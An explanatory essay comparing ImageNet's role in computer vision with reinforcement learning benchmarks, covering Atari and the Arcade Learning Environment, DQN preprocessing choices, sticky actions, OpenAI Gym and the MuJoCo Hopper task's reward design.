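# Why reinforcement learning has no ImageNet, and whether its benchmarks shape which advances get made

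## What ImageNet did for computer vision

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a numerical reward. Computer vision deals with interpreting images. Researchers in both fields judge a new method by running it on a benchmark, a shared test with agreed rules and a score. For most of the 2010s, the most important benchmark in computer vision was a yearly contest on labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and the neural networks that won it spread through the field. RL researchers have built many benchmarks, but none has been as important in their field.

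### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of labeled images organized by the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English words. Its creators searched the web for photographs matching each noun, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to vote on whether each photograph was a correct match. By August 2014 the collection held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

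The contest, which began in 2010, used a fixed subset of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that from 2012 on, entrants got 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images to check their progress and 100,000 test images, spread over 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds. The organisers kept the test labels secret. Teams sent their predictions to a server and learned their scores when the competition closed.

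The contest scored programs by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. Programs got five guesses because each photograph had only one label, and a program shown a strawberry next to an apple could not know which fruit the labeller meant. The organisers also tried a stricter measure that counted only the first guess, and another that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so the organisers kept the simplest.

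| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 trained a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed summaries of each image. AlexNet learned directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers slide small filters across the whole picture, so a pattern learned in one corner is also recognized in the others. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes eight learned layers with 60 million adjustable weights, which took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. A version that also learned from extra ImageNet pictures had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.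 The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority entered deep convolutional networks.

ResNet, the 2015 winner, is the clearest case of a gain from architecture, meaning a network's layers, their size and how they connect. A deeper network should do at least as well as a shallower one, since the extra layers could simply copy their input forward, but in practice training did not find that solution. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper network's first guess was wrong on 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for the shallower one. It also did worse on the training images, so the cause was not that it had memorised them.

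Their remedy was a shortcut that carries the input *x* of a small block of layers past those layers and adds it to the result. The block then outputs F(*x*) + *x*, so its layers have to learn only the correction F. If the block should just copy its input, training can push the weights in F towards zero. The shortcuts add no weights, yet the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed. A combination of six such networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the contest.

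A trained human gets about 5% on this measure, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so ResNet had already done better. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

The contest helped these designs spread, but it did not invent them. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such challenges, calls ImageNet a catalyst and test bed for the designs and denies that it provoked them. Convolutional networks are older than ImageNet, and another group was working on a similar kind of shortcut when ResNet appeared. When an idea was good, it produced a visibly lower error rate on a test that everybody understood, and people copied it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives two further examples, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers), which the field adopted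 because they improved ImageNet results.

### Did the progress hold up?

Thousands of researchers used ImageNet for years. Outside the contest, most papers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Researchers kept whatever scored well on those images, so some of the progress might not carry over to other images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check whether existing models would do as well on new images. They collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as before and recorded how often workers picked each photograph as an example of its category. They then sampled ten images per category,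 10,000 in all, with selection rates matching those of the original test set, and ran a decade's worth of models on them.

Every model got worse, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points when only the first guess counts. The authors put the loss at about five years of progress. The order of the models, though, hardly changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% accuracy and stayed in 64th place. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped from first to third, overtaken by models that had been within a point or so of it. A straight line fits the whole collection well:

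new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A slope above 1 means the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Chance in which images were selected does not explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point either way.

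That leaves the pictures, and Recht and colleagues could show how sensitive the scores are to them. When they rebuilt the set from the same pool but took the photographs that workers had picked most often, average accuracy came out 2.1 points *above* the original. With the matched selection rates it was 11.8 points below. Both sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source. So an accuracy figure partly measures how the test's makers filtered their images. (One form of overfitting survives the experiment: if years of reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would look just as it does.)

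Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about how accurate a model will be on other pictures. The ranking is enough to track progress in engineering.

Model rankings on ImageNet do not always hold on other versions of the dataset. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, trained mainly on unlabeled images, on several variants. The top three kept their places on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt set, but on a set of sketches the leader dropped to eighth and the third-placed model came first. These networks were trained on photographs and tested on sketches without retraining, which is a harder test than whether a design still wins after retraining on the new images. The question about designs is the one that matters to a field choosing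 which methods to build on.

### A yardstick

Three properties made ImageNet useful in this way, and any candidate for the same role in RL can be held against them.

1. Everyone runs the same test. Teams trained on the same images, faced the same test images and got one number, computed one way. Common training data matters here as much as the common test: *Position* (2025), a paper against grading AI with human exams, points out that model rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.
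2. Rankings are stable. A method that beats another on the benchmark also beats it on a fresh version of the benchmark, even if both scores shift.
3. Winning designs work elsewhere. He and colleagues swapped a residual network into an existing system for locating objects in pictures, changed nothing else, and improved its score on COCO, a separate dataset, by 28% in relative terms. The main ImageNet designs also keep their order when retrained from scratch on a deliberately different dataset, as Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, found, though *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) shows a much weaker link on small datasets.

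### How reinforcement learning works

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the simulated or real world it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then produces a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, nowadays usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it.

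The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P giving the probability of each next state, and a rule R giving the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return over the T steps of an episode:

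$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state and *a* is the action at step *t*. The policy samples the action, and the environment samples what happens next. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that earlier rewards count more. The agent normally doesn't know P or R and learns about them by acting.

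*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, as its case study. In the common version, the robot has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, and the agent controls it by applying a twisting force at each of three joints. At every step, the agent earns a bonus for staying upright and a bonus for forward speed, minus a small penalty for using large forces. The episode ends early if the robot falls over.

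To start a training run, the researcher chooses the hyperparameters (settings fixed in advance, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be) and a seed, the number that fixes the run's randomness. The policy network starts with random weights, so the first forces are random too, the robot falls over almost at once, and the return is tiny. The algorithm stores the observations, actions and rewards. After a batch of these episodes, it adjusts the weights so that the actions in the episodes that lasted a little longer become more likely. The changed policy then produces new episodes in the simulator, which lead to new adjustments, perhaps for a million steps. With luck the robot learns to stand, then to lurch forward, then to hop. At the end the researcher averages the trained policy's return over several episodes, then repeats the whole process with other seeds, because one run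 may have been lucky. Voelcker and colleagues used 30 seeds.

Reinforcement learning has several difficulties that ImageNet classification does not. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of labeled images, whereas an RL agent generates its own data by acting. Better policies reach situations that worse ones never see, so two algorithms in the same environment end up learning from different data. When a simulated robot falls, the agent isn't told which of its several hundred actions caused the fall. Returns, the total rewards agents collect, also have no natural scale. Readers can interpret a 5% error rate directly, but to interpret a return of 2,000 on Hopper they need to know how that environment assigns reward.

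### What a benchmark is in RL

A task is an environment with a reward rule, start conditions and an end condition, and a suite is a named collection of tasks released together. Voelcker and colleagues define a benchmark as a software library or dataset that comes with guidelines for its standard use and "predefined, rankable performance metrics" for comparing algorithms, so a suite needs both to be a benchmark.

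A benchmark differs from a test environment built for one job. An engineer may tune an algorithm in a simulator of a real robot, and if the robot then walks, the simulator has served its purpose. People who train agents on Atari video games usually aren't interested in the games themselves, but use them as stand-ins for problems that are harder to write down. So for a benchmark, unlike the engineer's simulator, it matters whether success predicts success on anything else. Voelcker and colleagues propose as a minimum requirement that an algorithm that does well in a benchmark environment should also do well in others with similar objectives.

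Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark in ordinary machine learning as a defined prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public ranking. RL can easily copy the metric and the ranking, but it lacks the fixed dataset, and its problem is much less settled. People sorted photographs into categories before anyone built a test for it. Voelcker and colleagues point out that RL starts from a mathematical object, the Markov decision process, that can be arbitrarily complex. A board game and a walking robot both fit the definition, which gives no reason to treat either as more representative of the rest.

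That may fully explain why RL has no benchmark with ImageNet's three properties. But researchers may have been able to build one and had reasons not to, or they may have built one that others declined to use. Only the history of the attempts can show which happened.

ImageNet's data and scoring were fixed, so a team that wanted a higher score had good reason to look for a better network, and better networks proved useful throughout computer vision. An RL task offers many other things to adjust, such as how the agent explores or how the algorithm rescales rewards, and an adjustment that helps with one robot or game may be worthless for the next. A second question is whether the tasks RL researchers happened to choose steered them towards such adjustments and away from general network designs.

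## From single test problems to Atari games and OpenAI Gym, 1983 to 2016

The oldest standard tasks in RL are small control problems that a computer can simulate in almost no time. In cart-pole, an RL test problem since 1983, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In Mountain Car, from a 1990 doctoral thesis, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill in front of it. The agent observes the car's position and velocity and chooses at each step to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. It loses one point per step until the car reaches the top. To get there, the car has to back up the opposite slope first and gain speed on the way down.

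Researchers usually tuned an algorithm on one of these tasks and then reported its score on the same task. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that such a score can mean little. Researchers already knew the best policy for Mountain Car, so a "learning algorithm" that played this policy from the first episode and never changed it would beat every real learner on the task, but would fail on almost anything else. Milder versions of this problem are hard to avoid, because anyone who sets an algorithm's learning rate, exploration strategy or observation encoding by testing on Mountain Car is putting knowledge of Mountain Car into the algorithm.

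### Why RL had no held-out test set

Most of machine learning guards against this with test data that the designer hasn't seen, as ImageNet did. An RL agent produces its own data, so there is no fixed dataset to divide into training and test sets. The evaluator can always run new episodes of Mountain Car, but they test the agent on the same task. Researchers also don't need to test agents on other tasks to claim success, because success means a high return on the training task.

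In a follow-up, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) named the problem evaluation overfitting, which occurs when a method scores well on the test but not on the wider range of problems it is meant for. They thought simulators made RL especially prone to it. Someone designing an RL algorithm can run the simulator without limit and may know the test environment thoroughly before the official run begins, whereas someone designing an image classifier has limited data and stays somewhat unsure what the test will contain.

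Whiteson and colleagues accept that an engineer who only wants to solve Mountain Car should tune a method to Mountain Car. They call it fitting when a designer customises a method to its target problems, and overfitting only when this makes the method perform worse on those problems. But if the target is a single known environment, they add, there is nothing left to learn, and a planning algorithm could compute the policy directly. Learning is useful when the agent is uncertain about its environment, so the test should include that uncertainty.

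Their remedy is to draw the test environments from a distribution. Let Θ be a set of environments and μ a rule giving the probability of each. The evaluator draws an environment θ for each trial, lets the agent learn in it, and averages the scores:

$$\text{score}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[S(x,\theta)\right]$$

Here S(*x*, θ) is the score that agent *x* gets in environment θ. The 2008 RL Competition, which the authors helped to organise, ran this way. In its helicopter task, the agent had to keep a helicopter hovering in wind whose speed changed from trial to trial.

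The designer may know the distribution of environments and practise on as many samples from it as they like, because the final test uses new ones. In a stricter version, the designer gets only a fixed set of practice environments and the distribution stays secret. This version is the closest to ImageNet's arrangement, but Whiteson and colleagues doubted that it could last beyond a single competition. A trusted third party has to run the agents, and the distribution has to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to compare new methods with old ones.

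They tried the open version on variants of three tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. Each variant added random noise to the movements and distorted the observations by scaling, shifting or inverting them. They compared three forms of tile coding, which covers the space of observations with overlapping grids so that the agent can treat nearby situations alike. The adaptive form stretched its grids to fit the observations it received, the fixed form used grids wide enough for every variant, and the "cheater" was given the true range for each variant in advance. For each form they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 variants, then ran the best on 100 new ones. The adaptive form clearly beat the fixed one on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater.

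On the ordinary Mountain Car this advantage would disappear, because the designer can look up the range of positions and type it in. A single-task test does not reward adaptability, which is one way the choice of tasks can steer people towards problem-specific methods. The paper acknowledges that the distribution was built to favour the adaptive form, so the experiment shows only that such a test can detect this kind of generality.

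Somebody still has to choose the distribution, and a method can overfit to that too. There was also a reasonable case against pursuing generality. Whiteson and colleagues quote Lane and Smart, who thought Markov decision processes "so general as to be nearly useless" for many practical purposes and wanted to divide RL into special cases. Lane and Smart's proposal did not become normal practice. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) cites the 2009 paper for the complaint that many results still rest on a small set of environments.

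### Atari games

Whiteson's group got variety by distorting old tasks, while *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) got it from games that other people had written. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) connects an agent to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with 128 bytes of memory and more than 500 games. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and picks one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score. The emulator can run up to 100 times faster than the real console. Bellemare's group liked the games because they were varied, interesting to people, and designed with no RL algorithm in mind.

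The ALE also came with a held-out test. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their algorithms on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They picked 50 others at random from a list of 123 suitable games and used them only for the final evaluation, which ideally happens once, with no changes to the algorithm afterwards. The agent still learned each test game from scratch over 5,000 episodes, so the split only kept designers from tuning the algorithm to those games.

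Testing on unseen games immediately exposed a weakness in DISCO, a method that detected objects on the screen and gave the learner their positions and speeds. DISCO did reasonably well on the tuning games, scoring 755 points on Asterix, where the other learners scored between 860 and 987. On Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70 points while a simpler method scored 3,365. On the tuning games alone, DISCO would have looked like a sensible, slightly weaker alternative.

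The Atari benchmark had a common test, and its split between tuning games and test games gave it a protection against tuning that ImageNet papers using the public validation images lacked. Researchers adopted the games but mostly ignored the split. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that some teams chose hyperparameters on the whole suite and others chose them separately for each game. By 2025, papers commonly tuned and reported on the same games, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025). Unlike ImageNet, the Atari benchmark had no private test server to enforce the split. A team that tunes on every game will probably score higher than one that tunes on five, and readers can't tell from the table of results that tuning caused the difference.

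### DQN and what it needed to play Atari

The deep Q-network, or DQN, made the games famous. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network on seven games without adjusting the architecture or learning algorithm between games. An extended version in *Nature* in 2015 covered dozens of games.

The network takes in the screen and outputs one number per joystick action, an estimate *q* of the discounted future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number and sometimes a random one. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

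$$R_{t+1}+\gamma\max_a \tilde q(S_{t+1},a)$$

which is the reward that actually followed plus the best estimate for the next screen, discounted by γ. The estimate with the tilde comes from an older copy of the network that the program updates less often, which keeps the target from shifting all the time. DQN also stores past experience and trains on samples from it. Disabling this replay badly hurt performance, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

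To compare games with unrelated scoring systems, the *Nature* paper rescaled each result against random play and a professional games tester:

$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

This became the standard measure, but the range of possible scores varies widely between games. In Skiing, random play scores about −17,098 points, the human player −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can score above roughly 108%. In Beam Rider, one later agent reached 27,469%.

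Running one set of hyperparameters on all these games took some preparation of the games, and much of it stayed in use.

The crudest step is reward clipping, which replaces every reward with −1, 0 or +1. DQN does this because point values vary enormously between games, which makes it hard to find one learning rate for all of them. After clipping, the agent cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as Castro notes, although the published result is still the raw score. Bellemare and colleagues had used a gentler fix, dividing each reward by the first non-zero reward in the game.

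With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action only every few frames and the emulator repeats it in between. The original ALE experiments skipped five frames, and DQN made four the usual number. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues used three for Space Invaders because the blinking lasers were invisible at four. Later agents merge the last two frames by keeping each pixel's higher value, which removes most of the flicker. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work in which agents did better on some games with longer skips, up to 180 frames, or three seconds of play.

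Frame stacking gives the network the last four pictures at once, because a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. This fixed, very short memory is enough for many Atari games, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be enough elsewhere.

The 2015 version of DQN also trained for 200 million frames per game, and later papers did the same to make their results comparable. Machado and colleagues estimate that this is about 38 days of continuous play. A later convention allowed only 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues object that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, because progress on the hard ones is unlikely in that time.

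In practice, "DQN" includes several decisions about Atari that anyone applying it to another problem has to make again. This doesn't make it a bad algorithm.

### The last few games

By 2020 the best agents scored far above the human tester on most games but very poorly on a few. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games of the usual list. In the table, R2D2 and Never Give Up are earlier agents from the same lineage, and MuZero plans with a learned model. The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100%.

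| Agent | Games above human | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 94.3% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 3,422% | 1,360% | 95.1% |
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% |

MuZero ranks first by mean and median score but last by capped mean, and on Venture it did no better than random play. Its ranking therefore depends on which average researchers choose, a choice they would not face if the field had one agreed measure like ImageNet's top-5 error.

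The remaining games were hard for different reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, the agent may need hundreds of actions before it gets any reward. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the agent has to connect that reward with a mistake it made long before.

Agent57 inherits from Never Give Up a second, internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains 32 policies, and policy *j* learns from the combined reward

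$$r_j = r^{e}+\beta_j r^{i}$$

where r^e is the game's reward, r^i the novelty reward and β_j the weight that the policy gives to novelty. Each policy also has its own discount factor. Some policies therefore explore and care about the near future, while others play for points over a long horizon.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues made three changes to this design, each of which mattered most in a different game. They estimated the two kinds of reward with separate networks, which took the agent from random play to nearly optimal on Surround. Capturing the opponent in that game earns a point but ends the round, so an agent rewarded for exploring tends to keep wandering instead. They also doubled the stretch of past play over which the network learns to 160 steps, which helped most on Solaris. Finally, they added a controller that picks one of the 32 policies before each episode, based on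 how well each has scored recently. On Skiing, the controller quickly settles on a very high discount factor. R2D2 with its discount factor fixed at 0.9999 also beats the human at Skiing, but it becomes unstable across the full set of games.

Agent57 needed about 5 billion frames to beat the human benchmark score on 51 Atari games. It needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to do so on Skiing.

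"Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" makes a fair case that its agent is a general method rather than a collection of repairs. The agent uses no information about individual games, its separate networks did not lower the score on any of the ten hard games used to compare versions, and its controller also helped the simpler R2D2. But those ten games were among the 57 used for the final score. Because no games were held back, the experiment doesn't show how much these additions would help on a new game. The original split between development and test games would have given at least a partial answer.

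Kapturowski and colleagues later got the same result with 390 million frames, 200 times fewer. One of their four main changes was to use the NFNet, an image-classification network that performs very well on ImageNet without the usual normalisation layers. They had found several common kinds of normalisation harmful in their own setting. The architecture moved from image classification to RL, as one would expect if only image classification had a shared place to try out architectures.

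### One benchmark, many settings

Castro went through the software and found that "trained on Atari" specifies little. Frame skip, frame stacking, the available actions and the condition that ends an episode are all options. In experiments with DQN on five games, with five seeds each, changing these options greatly altered the learning curves.

The Atari joystick allows 18 actions, but many are redundant in a given game. Most libraries offer only the useful ones by default, such as eight in Phoenix, which makes the problem easier and means that action sets differ between games. Pong and Breakout used a paddle with continuous movement on the original console, and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) reduced this to discrete moves left and right.

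Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the training software can end an episode either when the game is over or whenever the player loses a life. If episodes end at each lost life, the agent learns as if losing a life cuts off all future reward. DQN was trained this way in 2015. Later work found that this could harm performance, and Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. Castro found in 2025 that ending episodes at each lost life is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Because the end condition is part of the task, two researchers who run DQN on Breakout, one with Dopamine's defaults and the other with CleanRL's, are training on different tasks, possibly without either knowing it.

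The choice of games varies as well, and later sections return to how much that can change which algorithm wins.

### Sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so the same moves from the start of a game always led to the same result. An agent can exploit this without looking at the screen. To show how well this can work, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that remembers the sequences of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally varies it. An earlier evaluation had found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

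Their countermeasure was the sticky action. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. The agent can't predict exactly when its move will take effect, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. It can still change its mind at any moment, which matters in a game like Q\*bert, where one move too many sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. They ran both programs for 50 million frames, with and without the change:

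| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's performance collapses while DQN's barely changes, so DQN had learned to respond to the screen. The usual safeguard until then was to begin each episode with a random number of idle moves. This would not have caught the Brute, because the game is deterministic once play begins.

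Sticky actions address memorised moves but not the tuning problem. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports agents with equally perfect training rewards but drastically different test results, and finds that adding randomness does not necessarily prevent or reveal overfitting.

The same paper by Machado and colleagues recommended using sticky actions, returning to the tuning and test split, and not using the lost-life signal. Sticky actions are now the default in the ALE software, at the recommended 25% probability. The other two, which researchers or library authors had to choose themselves, caught on much less. In Atari, at least, people seem to follow the rules already in the code.

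### OpenAI Gym

In April 2016 OpenAI released the public beta of Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing RL algorithms. OpenAI wrote that large labelled datasets such as ImageNet had driven progress in supervised learning, and that the closest equivalent in RL would be "a large and diverse collection of environments". The obstacles, in its view, were that existing collections had too little variety and were often hard to set up, and that papers used slightly different versions of the same environment. A different reward rule or set of actions could drastically change an environment's difficulty.

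Gym brought the existing suites together in one collection. It included cart-pole and other classic control problems, the Atari games through the ALE, small algorithmic puzzles such as reversing a sequence, Go on a small board, and robots simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine.

OpenAI Gym standardised the interface between agents and environments. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) describe its two basic commands in *OpenAI Gym*. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. An agent written for one environment could then run on another with very little new code. Each environment also had a version number, as in Hopper-v0, which changed whenever the environment did, so that nobody would unknowingly compare scores from different versions.

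Gym did not prescribe how long to train, how many seeds to run, or which environments to use for tuning and which for testing. Brockman and colleagues thought a hidden test would be too expensive, because it would mean running everyone's code on unseen environments. They relied instead on peer review to check whether an algorithm had overfitted to its tasks, and asked users who uploaded a result to add a write-up with their parameters and source code so that others could judge it.

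OpenAI also decided against traditional leaderboards, arguing that people can overfit or hand-craft a solution to a particular task and that generality matters more than the score. The worry is reasonable, and Whiteson's group would have shared it. But Gym adopted ImageNet's idea of a large shared collection without its ranking or hidden test.

The version numbers did not fully specify the task an agent faced, because researchers usually put further software, called wrappers, between the environment and the agent. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports Atari experiments on version 5 of the games in Gymnasium, Gym's successor. That version already repeats each action for four frames. A wrapper then repeated each of those steps four times, so the agents chose an action once every 16 frames.

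## MuJoCo: how its robot tasks became standard and what they measured, 2012 to 2024

Gym's robot tasks ran on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine. A user gives it a file describing a machine's rigid parts, hinges and motors. At each tick of simulated time, usually a few thousandths of a second, the engine adds up gravity, the motor forces and the forces wherever something touches the ground. It then calculates how each joint accelerates and updates the positions and velocities. Whoever writes a task on top of the engine supplies the goals and rewards. RL researchers often write that they tested a method "on MuJoCo", meaning on tasks that run on the engine.

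Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented MuJoCo in 2012 as a tool for model-based control, in which a planner tries many action sequences in the simulator, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a critical 2018 essay by Irpan, a researcher at Google Brain, points to a 2012 demonstration in which this method moved simulated robots convincingly, in near real time and without any training. So planners could already make such robots move well when RL researchers adopted them. A typical RL agent has a harder job, because it has no access to the simulator's internal workings and has to learn everything by acting.

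MuJoCo also cost money. Todorov's company, Roboti, sold licences, with a free trial and free licences for students, so most people had to pay to run the robot tasks in Gym, even though Gym itself was free. *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) announced on 18 October 2021 that DeepMind had bought the engine and made it free to use. *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022) reported that the whole codebase was public by May 2022. The tasks had become standard years earlier, when most users still had to pay.

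### Five robots

The Atari games could not serve as a test for robot control. DQN and similar algorithms have to compare every available action, which is easy with 18 joystick moves, but a robot's motors accept any force within a range. Cutting each motor's range into ten levels still gives 1,000 actions for a robot with three motors and 10^17 for one with 17. Researchers therefore developed other algorithms for continuous actions and needed other tasks to test them on. RL never had one test that everybody could run, partly because not every algorithm could run on every task.

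Five of Gym's MuJoCo tasks became the usual set. The numbers below are for version 4.

| Task | Robot | Observation size | Motors | Bonus per step for staying up | Does a fall end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, level body | 17 | 6 | none | no |
| Walker2d | two legs, upright body | 17 | 6 | 1 | yes |
| Ant | four legs | 27 | 8 | 1 | yes |
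| Humanoid | two legs, two arms | 376 | 17 | 5 | yes |

In all five tasks, the agent earns reward for moving forward. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d can move only within a vertical plane, so they cannot fall sideways.

The tasks came from people who were developing algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues trace Hopper to a 2011 paper on planning by Erez, Tassa and Todorov. In 2015, John Schulman and others used Hopper to test their RL algorithm, TRPO, and a DeepMind group that included Erez and Tassa then used it to test theirs, DDPG. Schulman went on to co-write Gym, which gave other researchers a convenient package of tasks he had already used to show that his own method worked.

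In January 2018, *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) called the Gym tasks the "de-facto benchmark in continuous RL". A month later Irpan ranked them second in popularity to Atari. He explained that the simulator tracks the position of every part of the robot, so writing a reward rule is much easier than it would be on a real machine, where the designer would need sensors for everything the rule depends on.

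### Hopper, term by term

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, defines the current version of the task on its documentation page, *Hopper*. The observation has 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles (torso, thigh, leg and foot) and six velocities. The action has three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the three hinges. The observation leaves out the horizontal position, which encourages a policy that behaves the same way wherever the robot is.

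The reward at each step is

$$r = 1 + \frac{x_{\text{after}}-x_{\text{before}}}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The 1 is the bonus for staying upright. The fraction is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, since each step lasts 0.008 seconds. The last term penalizes large torques, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the three action values. The penalty cannot exceed 0.003 per step, so it barely affects the reward.

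Each episode starts with the robot upright and almost motionless, with random changes of at most 0.005 to each position and velocity. The episode ends after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds), or earlier if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or below, the torso tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more, or any other number in the state becomes extremely large.

A hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points for staying upright and nothing for speed, and loses at most 3 points for using its motors. *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022) describes a trained Hopper agent that averaged 989 points and seemed to settle on doing nothing until time ran out.

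Returns above 1,000 are hard to interpret as well. A robot can earn 2,000 by moving at 1 metre per second for the whole episode, or by moving at 3 metres per second and falling over halfway through. The documentation lists a "reward threshold" of 3,800, which a robot reaches if it stays up throughout and averages 2.8 metres per second, covering about 22 metres.

Standing still is also a trap for a learner. Suppose the agent discounts future reward by 0.99 per step, a common choice. Standing still forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Moving at 1 metre per second earns 2 points per step, so doing that forever is worth 200. But an agent that attempts it and falls after *n* steps gets only

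$$2\times\frac{1-0.99^{\,n}}{1-0.99}$$

For *n* = 50 that is 79, which is worse than standing still. The attempt beats standing still only if the robot stays up for at least about 69 steps, and an agent that has just learned to balance will often fall sooner.

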